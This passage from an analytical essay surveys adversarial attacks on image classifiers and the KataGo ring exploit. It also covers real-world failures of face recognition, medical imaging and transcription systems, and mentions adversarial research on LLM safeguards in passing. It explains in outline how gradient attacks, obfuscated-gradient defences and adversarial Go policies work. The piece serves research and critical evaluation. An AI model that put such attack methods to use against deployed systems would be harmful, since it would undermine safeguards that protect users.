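WMT's organisers made their 2025 test harder by choosing difficult passages. Adversarial testers go further by searching for the worst case. They have tested deep image classifiers this way since 2013 and superhuman Go programs since at least 2020.

### Known before the claim of superhuman accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013, fourteen months before Microsoft became the first to announce that a computer had beaten people on ImageNet. They started with photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choice. The search worked on every image they tried. In the published examples, a person can hardly see any difference, but AlexNet labelled each altered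 picture an ostrich.

Random noise did far less harm than targeted changes. One small network misread every MNIST digit after targeted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors.

Christian Szegedy was also the first author of the paper on GoogLeNet, the system that won the ImageNet contest in 2014. That December, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that altering a photograph's pixels by about one brightness step in 256 could change GoogLeNet's answer. The 2015 declaration therefore didn't hide this failure from specialists, since Szegedy had helped both to build the previous record-holder and to discover the failure.

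### Why tiny changes add up

Researchers first thought that deep networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because the networks were complex. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a much simpler model is also vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

Suppose a program tells cats from dogs in greyscale photographs of 100 by 100 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the 10,000 results, and answers "dog" if the total is above zero and "cat" if it is below zero. The weights are about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. One photograph of a cat scores −1.

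An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness levels in a digital image. She brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so each change raises the score. The score rises by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2, from −1 to +1, and the program answers "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02.

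In general, the targeted change moves the total by e × m × n, where e is the limit per pixel, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. Adding pixels increases the combined effect without making the change to any one pixel easier to see.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a limit of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change that large but can still read the digits.

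Researchers build deep networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. An attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel affects the network's error, and then shift every pixel by a fixed amount, e, in the direction that increases the error. This one-step attack made a deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Near-linearity is only one of several proposed explanations for this weakness, and theorists were still working on the question in 2026, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows.

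### Training for the worst case

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answers to the altered images. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on randomly altered digits instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem:

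min over θ of E[ max over d of L(x + d, y; θ) ], with every |dᵢ| ≤ e.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and d for the attacker's change. L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make the average error on the changed images as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same problem with d fixed at zero.

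The inner part can be solved exactly for the cat and dog program. The worst change moves the score towards the wrong side by e × Σ|wᵢ|, which is 2. That is enough to change the answer, because the cat's score was only 1 away from zero. Suppose training leads the program to use only 1,000 pixels, with weights of 0.03, and the cat still scores −1. The worst change now moves the score by 0.02 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 0.6, so the answer stays "cat". But the program no longer uses nine tenths of each picture, so it may well make more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

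Deep networks have no such formula for the worst change, so researchers approximate it by taking many small steps along the gradient while staying within the limit. The network learns to resist the changes this search can find, and only the kind of change the researchers chose. For example, training against faint changes to every pixel gives limited protection against large changes to a few pixels.

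### Defences announced and broken

Robustness researchers have also made premature claims of success. The ICLR conference of 2018 accepted nine papers whose defenses were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, though without a mathematical proof. In February, before the conference met, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported breaking six of the defenses completely and a seventh partly.

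| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the picture before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up the picture | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The rows use different datasets and limits, so they show only how far each claim fell.

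All seven defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attack that follows the gradient has nothing to follow and stops. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient, and kept the real encoding when checking the classifier's answer. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training turned out to be less robust than adversarial training alone.

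The original results contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut the defended classifier's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the classifier cut it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the full-access attack must have been weak.

A failed attack can't show that a defence works, because a different attack may succeed. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs correctly, but one attack fools it on 300 of them and a second fools it on 400, including 250 of the first 300. Together the attacks succeed on 450 photographs, so the classifier's worst-case accuracy is at most 55%. Further attacks can lower that figure but not raise it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while the defender has to show that none exists.

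This is a version of the experimenters' regress, because researchers judge a defence by the attacks it survives and an attack by the defences it breaks. They can partly avoid this circularity. For example, if the tester removes the limit on how much an image can be changed, any competent attack should succeed every time, so a failure means the attack is faulty. A proof also settles whether a defence works, as one settled checkers, but only for the changes it covers. Athalye and colleagues left two other papers from the same conference out of their tests because those papers offered proofs.

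The two remaining defences both used adversarial training and withstood the attacks, though they came with more modest claims. Madry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

This episode supports the provocation prediction. The claims were specific, and Athalye and colleagues could test them with little effort, partly because four of the nine papers had complete public code. The false claims did little to stop research on adversarial examples, but they meant that most of one conference's work on defences made no progress.

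### Robust accuracy today

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many researchers accept as a strong test. On CIFAR-10, the attacks can usually change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers from this leaderboard, with robust accuracy between 43.21% and 70.69%. The best one dates from 2023, and the leaderboard includes later models, so the record may be somewhat higher. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of the unaltered pictures right and close to none of the altered ones. Since 2018, researchers have raised robust accuracy from 47% to about 71%, on small pictures and against a change few people would notice. Because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, the true robust accuracy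 may be lower than 71%.

*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 on the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, and 30 for ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is half as large. These counts are not evidence of neglect after 2015. The count dates from July 2026 but includes nothing newer than 2024, which might mean that interest has since faded or only that nobody has updated the list.

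Much of the field has moved on to attacks on the safeguards of language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image test has a clear limit on the attacker, a definite wrong answer, and an automatic search that finds better attacks than people do. The newer problems mostly lack all three, so researchers can't easily tell whether a defence has improved anything. Because progress on the simpler image problem has been slow, Rando and colleagues doubt that the field will do better on the vaguer ones. They recommend working on narrower questions with exact answers.

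If they are right, many researchers left the image problem because a new and more important kind of system had appeared, even though the problem was largely unsolved and no one had declared it solved. Anyone who blames a declaration for a similar move elsewhere has to rule out the simpler explanation that researchers left to work on a more important system.

### Were small changes the right test?

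In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that most papers on defences studied toy games unrelated to any particular security concern. They asked anyone who claimed to be improving security to describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would have to follow the game's rules.

It is hard to think of a realistic attack that requires invisible changes to an image. Someone who wants to get a banned photograph past a website's filter doesn't care whether viewers can tell that it has been altered. They can crop it, tilt it or add a border, and a classifier that resists changes of 8 brightness levels may fail on all of these. Practitioners seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but remarked that the subject "looks futuristic".

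Defenders of the small-change test reply that passing it is necessary for security, though not sufficient. An attacker who is free to do anything can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails against them isn't secure. Rando and colleagues add that the problem was hard enough to drive progress. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason unrelated to security. Tiny changes can often reduce a classifier to guessing even where it is more accurate than people, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy doesn't.

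These replies justify having the test, but not the amount of work that went into it. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Researchers began by asking how to make classifiers safe from attackers and ended up competing over accuracy at 8/255, which has a definite answer and a leaderboard. This resembles closure by redefinition of the problem. Some realistic threats may well have received less attention as a result, but this happened because robustness research had a convenient benchmark, and it had little to do with claims of superhuman accuracy.

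### AlphaGo and the programs that followed

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to solve the game as Schaeffer's team solved checkers, though researchers have proved the outcome of small local fights.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls a move in the second game so odd that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in all three games of a match. Ke once called the program perfect and doubted he could win even with a three-stone head start.

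DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and moved its team to other problems, though it also developed the method into AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi purely by playing against itself. Other developers built and publicly released Go programs using the same approach. The strongest of these is KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019.

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, each of which adds about one position. With a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human player.

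### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. An attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones cost it a large territory it would normally have controlled. A simple rule against early passing stopped this trick, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

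Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected program and found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins |
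|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 games |

At the last setting, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, and its success depends on a specific blind spot. Wu hypothesized that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same empty points several times and evaluates the ring as safe.

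People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs. The computer attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

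### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu responded within weeks. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions in which the trick was under way, many of them prepared by Wu by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the latest version at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

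In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They thought Go should be a favourable case for robustness because the programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and training already consists of playing against an opponent.

In one of their own defences, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Wu had suggested that the original network judged groups of stones by a local rule that failed on large groups.

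| Defence | Search per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Each row has a different attacker, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. Tseng and colleagues needed a stronger attacker to reach 56% with the same number of visits.

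The repeated contest partly protected KataGo. After nine rounds, it beat all the earlier attackers almost every time. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The exception was a trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid it. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

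The vision transformer also failed, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes about rings. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggested that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust.

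*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed such attacks among the imperfections of Go programs. In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known how, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nobody can test his claim about AlphaGo, because DeepMind never released the program. The trick has worked on so many similar programs that AlphaGo may well have shared the weakness, but Ke would have had to carry it out under match conditions against a program he had never practised against.

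Ordinary play has also become a little more competitive. In July 2026 the South Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. It describes Shin playing the second game carefully and conventionally to protect that lead. The match therefore doesn't show that the ring weakness persists, and it suggests that people are still well behind the program on equal terms.

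### Would earlier attention have found the weakness?

More than six years passed between Lee Sedol's defeat and the discovery of the ring attack. For part of that time, few people could have looked for it, because an attacker has to play a very large number of games against a copy of the program, and only DeepMind had AlphaGo. Strong Go programs became publicly available between 2017 and 2019. Training the ring attacker also took about 2,200 days of computing on a single high-end graphics chip, roughly 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. DeepMind could have supplied that much computing power in 2017, but most university groups could not.

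Ordinary use didn't reveal the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it. Players did find that Go programs misjudged ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn early, and sometimes overlooked the capture of a very large group. Wu fixed these failures in KataGo with special code. Because rings are so rare in normal games, players had little chance of noticing the problem, and it hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review games.

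Deliberately searching for weaknesses was more productive, and it began before 2022. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent to exploit a version of AlphaZero. Nearly all of them worked at DeepMind, so the company was still studying how such programs fail after it had retired AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent eventually won 90% of Go games against AlphaZero when AlphaZero played without search, and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

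So if researchers had looked earlier, they would probably have found a weakness of this kind, perhaps two or three years sooner. It is much less clear whether AlphaGo's reputation caused the delay. It may have discouraged some people from looking, but Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected a program so far above human level to be unusually hard to exploit. Finding the weakness sooner might not have led to a repair. Wu started working on a repair within weeks of learning about the ring attack, and a new attacker still won more than half its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo.

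## Failures in use: face recognition, medical imaging and transcription

KataGo's blind spot does its users little harm, but a police officer who uses an AI program to search for a face, or a nurse who uses one to screen patients, can seriously harm someone else by trusting a wrong answer. MacKenzie's certainty trough implies that such users will doubt a technology less than the specialists who know how it fails. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain more broadly that scholars, journalists and policymakers also tend to assume that AI products work.

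### Six thousand pairs of faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs, was a standard test of face recognition in the 2010s. *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features* (2015) describes the usual procedure, in which a program must distinguish 3,000 pairs of photographs that show the same person from 3,000 pairs that show two different people. In April 2014, *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* reported an accuracy of 98.52%, compared with 97.53% for people. On 6,000 pairs, that is about 89 mistakes for the program and 148 for people.

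People scored 97.53% on photographs cropped to the face and 99.20% on photographs cropped less tightly. Cropping is defensible, since hair or background can reveal who someone is, but the claim that software had beaten people depended on it. By February 2015 the claim no longer depended on cropping, because *DeepID3* (2015) reported 99.52% after correcting three wrong labels.

Specialists had reason to doubt that face recognition was solved. *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (2015) reported 99.50% accuracy on LFW but found that the system still performed clearly worse than people in a real security check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that 77.5% of LFW's images show men, and that for more than 30 years researchers had seen accuracy vary with race, sex and age. A 2011 study, for example, found that Western programs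 did better on white faces and East Asian programs on East Asian faces.

LFW also tests verification, which is easier than the identification police usually want. Verification compares two photographs, as a phone does when it checks its owner's face. Identification compares one photograph with everyone in a database, so the program has many more chances to be wrong. If it matches two different people with probability r, a search through N strangers produces N × r false matches on average, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

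The police database in St. Louis holds more than 250,000 mug shots, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

| False match rate, r | Average false matches among 250,000 strangers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 33,000 | 7.6 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

A program with the error rate in the first row would still have a 5% chance of getting all 3,000 of LFW's different-person pairs right. Even a perfect score on those pairs would therefore be weak evidence of how well a program could search a police database. The figures are only a rough guide, because the calculation treats comparisons as independent and some search programs don't compare one pair at a time.

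### Errors by group

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' gender classification programs on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the audit in August 2018 and added two companies that the first one had not covered.

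| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had cut their errors substantially, while the other two had error rates similar to those found in the first audit. Public criticism seems to have prompted the three companies to make repairs they could have made earlier. Microsoft reduced its errors by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. However, the companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so their systems may have improved less on other kinds.

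Both audits tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from recognizing a face to check someone's identity. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people often cited the gender results against recognition software anyway. Their study, for the US standards institute NIST, ran 189 recognition programs on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

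They counted false negatives, which are failures to match two photographs of the same person, and false positives, which are matches between two different people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, but false positive rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several programs from China had low false positive rates for East Asians, which suggests that training data was part of the cause.

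Readers drew opposite conclusions from these results. The Washington Post reported that some software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as white men. The Security Industry Association, the sellers' trade association, stressed in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that six suppliers had search programs with no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. Both statements are accurate, so a buyer needed to know which program it was getting. Grother and colleagues advised owners to test their software on their own photographs.

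According to NIST, nobody had previously studied these group differences in database searches. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) recounts that NIST had been testing face recognition since 2000, so the gap in research was long. But the gap began well before anyone claimed to beat people on LFW, so that claim can't have created it.

### What has improved since 2019

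Accuracy on good photographs has risen quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best program in March 2026 for comparing two mug shots misses about one true match in 500 when its threshold is set to allow one false match in a million. In a harder test, a leading mug-shot program missed about one in 30 people when it searched visa photographs for matches to kiosk pictures. Surveillance pictures are often much worse than kiosk pictures.

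The differences between groups have been harder to reduce. If false matches fall from 10 to 1 per million in one group and from 100 to 10 per million in another, both groups are ten times safer, but the second still faces ten times the risk. In NIST's March 2025 results, the most accurate program wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. That is the most extreme contrast available, and estimates for such narrow groups are noisy. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a company that sells face recognition, put the difference between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times, but gave no data.

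Some of the difference in false alarm rates between groups in a face recognition search comes from the database. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, one program's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match among the East Asian women. The remaining factor of roughly 60 comes from the program itself. With another program, every group's rate was within three times the rate for Eastern European women, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

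*Review of Demographic Fairness* (2025) surveys extensive research on the causes and measurement of differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and on remedies for them. Companies also still compete in NIST's tests, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in most of the search tests. But the US Government Accountability Office found that companies do most biometrics research and focus more on overall accuracy than on differences between groups, according to the Congressional Research Service. The question can also arise again with new kinds of system, such as chatbots used to compare faces. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) write in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* that the fairness of these chatbots remains "largely unexplored".

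The clearest sign that face recognition was treated as solved is that buyers kept using old software. Between 2018 and 2024 the German company Cognitec cut its false match rate for West African women over 65 from 1.9% to 0.5%, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The UK's national police database was still running the company's 2020 software when government scientists tested it and found higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec program in 2011 and never updated it before they stopped using it. Specialists had kept working to reduce these errors and had made progress, but the people whose faces these forces searched for did not benefit. Cost or slow procurement could explain this just as well as misplaced confidence.

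### Wrongful arrests

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later a detective ran a blurry video still of a man in a hood and surgical mask through the region's face recognition program. The program returned several names, and the detective built a case against one, Christopher Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first picked another man from a set of photographs, and officers then steered him to Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024.

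The program's manual called for a high-quality image, and the city's written policy described the results as "nonscientific" and ruled them out as the sole basis for any decision. In court the detective agreed that his method was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

The Washington Post examined detailed records from 23 US police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against their own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". This roughly fits MacKenzie's idea, since the people who wrote the manuals and policies expressed doubts that some officers did not share. But there is no evidence that those officers had heard of LFW or of any claim that software had beaten people at face recognition. They may have trusted the result because it came from a computer, as people often do. In a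 2012 study, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make wrong matches with prints that the software had put at the top of its list.

The number of known wrongful arrests varies by source and counting method. The Post found eight by January 2025. Yu and Wessler name fourteen people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), counts fifteen by June 2026. The ACLU campaigns against police use of face recognition and represents some of those arrested, but court records and dropped charges support many of the cases.

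Lawsuits over arrests based on face recognition matches continue. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, reports a complaint that police in North Dakota treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective in Florence over an arrest for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. Almost two years earlier, the Post reported that Florence police had arrested four people identified by face recognition without independent corroboration.

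### The program or the police?

In at least one of the Post's eight cases, the program correctly identified the man in a bank's video, Jason Vernau, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque. In other cases, the program picked the wrong person and officers overlooked plain evidence of the error. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though the suspect in the video was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man a New York victim had described.

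*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, published by Biometric Update, blames police for such reasons. The way investigators set up searches partly supports this view. Grother and colleagues explain that in an investigation the threshold is usually zero, so the program always returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, all of those faces are wrong. False matches therefore occur even when the program works as intended, and the differences in false positive rates that NIST measured don't affect how many faces it returns.

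That complicates the usual explanation of why most of the people wrongly arrested are Black. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) notes that seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black, and cites an ACLU finding that Black people are more likely to be in mug shot databases because police arrest them more often for minor crimes. The program's accuracy, the makeup of the database and the officers' conduct could each contribute, and eight cases are too few to separate their effects.

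Human checks are not a dependable remedy. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, scores for true and false matches were too similar to tell apart, so a person had to decide. People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. A trained examiner in Michigan wrongly chose Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates. After his lawsuit, Detroit agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant for someone the software has identified. This rule governs police procedure and works however accurate the software is.

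The rate of wrongful arrests involving face recognition is unknown. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of the technology in their first five years of using it, but nobody knows how many were mistaken. Most departments don't have to disclose that they used it, and nobody has independently tested the software on the kind of pictures detectives use. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than fifteen. The technology has also helped police find missing children and people who did commit crimes.

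### Radiologists and pneumonia

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

A year later Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford claimed "radiologist-level" detection of pneumonia for CheXNet, a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 420 test X-rays, its average F score (the measure used for finding names in text, here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists, the best of whom scored 0.442. The result supports a claim of parity on this test, but the test left out part of a radiologist's job because it provided no patient histories, which radiologists would normally consult.

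John Zech and colleagues (2018) tested how well this kind of network works at other hospitals, using 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, a network was significantly less accurate on X-rays from a hospital whose data it hadn't trained on.

Zech and colleagues also found a reason. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, and a network could identify an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. It could therefore score well by recognising the hospital. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

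| Method | Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on both hospitals | NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 |
| Ranking by hospital alone, ignoring the picture | NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.861 |
| Same network | Indiana | 0.815 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so someone could have matched most of the apparent skill on the first line without looking at a lung. This is distribution shift, and an ordinary test with X-rays from the same hospitals would not have revealed it. The re-test came within a year of the Stanford claim, so specialists did not neglect the problem. The study doesn't show how often products on sale have the same fault.

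### An eye test in Thai clinics

Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists in earlier tests. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, then watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The program rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to judge. Many clinics had no room they could darken, and nurses had little time to take each picture. Slow internet connections held up the queue.

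Refusing to judge a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the study's rules sent patients whose photographs were rejected to a specialist, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. This could mean a long journey and a day off work. The fault lay more in the plan for using the algorithm than in the algorithm itself. Google's researchers worked with the clinics to change the procedure, for instance by having an eye specialist review rejected photographs.

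Accounts of failure usually don't include a success rate, and the 2020 study alone would give readers too low an opinion of the program. In a later trial, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested it on more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai clinics. The program caught 91% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the same photographs. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

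### Radiology after the forecast

Hospitals kept training and recruiting radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, yet training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Programs now read some kinds of image very well, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose examinations and take responsibility for the result.

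The certainty trough fits this case badly because the most confident forecast came from a maker of the technology, and the users doubted it. One explanation is that Hinton was an insider to neural networks but an outsider to hospitals, while radiologists could see what the forecast left out. Radiologists also had a motive to doubt the forecast because it threatened their jobs.

The forecast may still have done some harm. In a survey of Canadian medical students by Bo Gong and colleagues (2019), about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said worry about AI had put them off. Declaring a task solved can discourage people from learning to do it. The record number of training places suggests that any lasting effect in the United States was small, though that figure measures places offered rather than applicants.

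The evidence for claims about medical AI was often weak. Raji and colleagues cite a review that found 81 non-randomised studies comparing deep learning with clinicians, but only ten randomised trials. The median non-randomised study used four experts, and more than 90% of these studies did not give full access to data and code.

### Whose speech the machines could transcribe

Four years after Microsoft claimed human parity on telephone speech, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested commercial transcription systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the two sets of recordings for age, sex and length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

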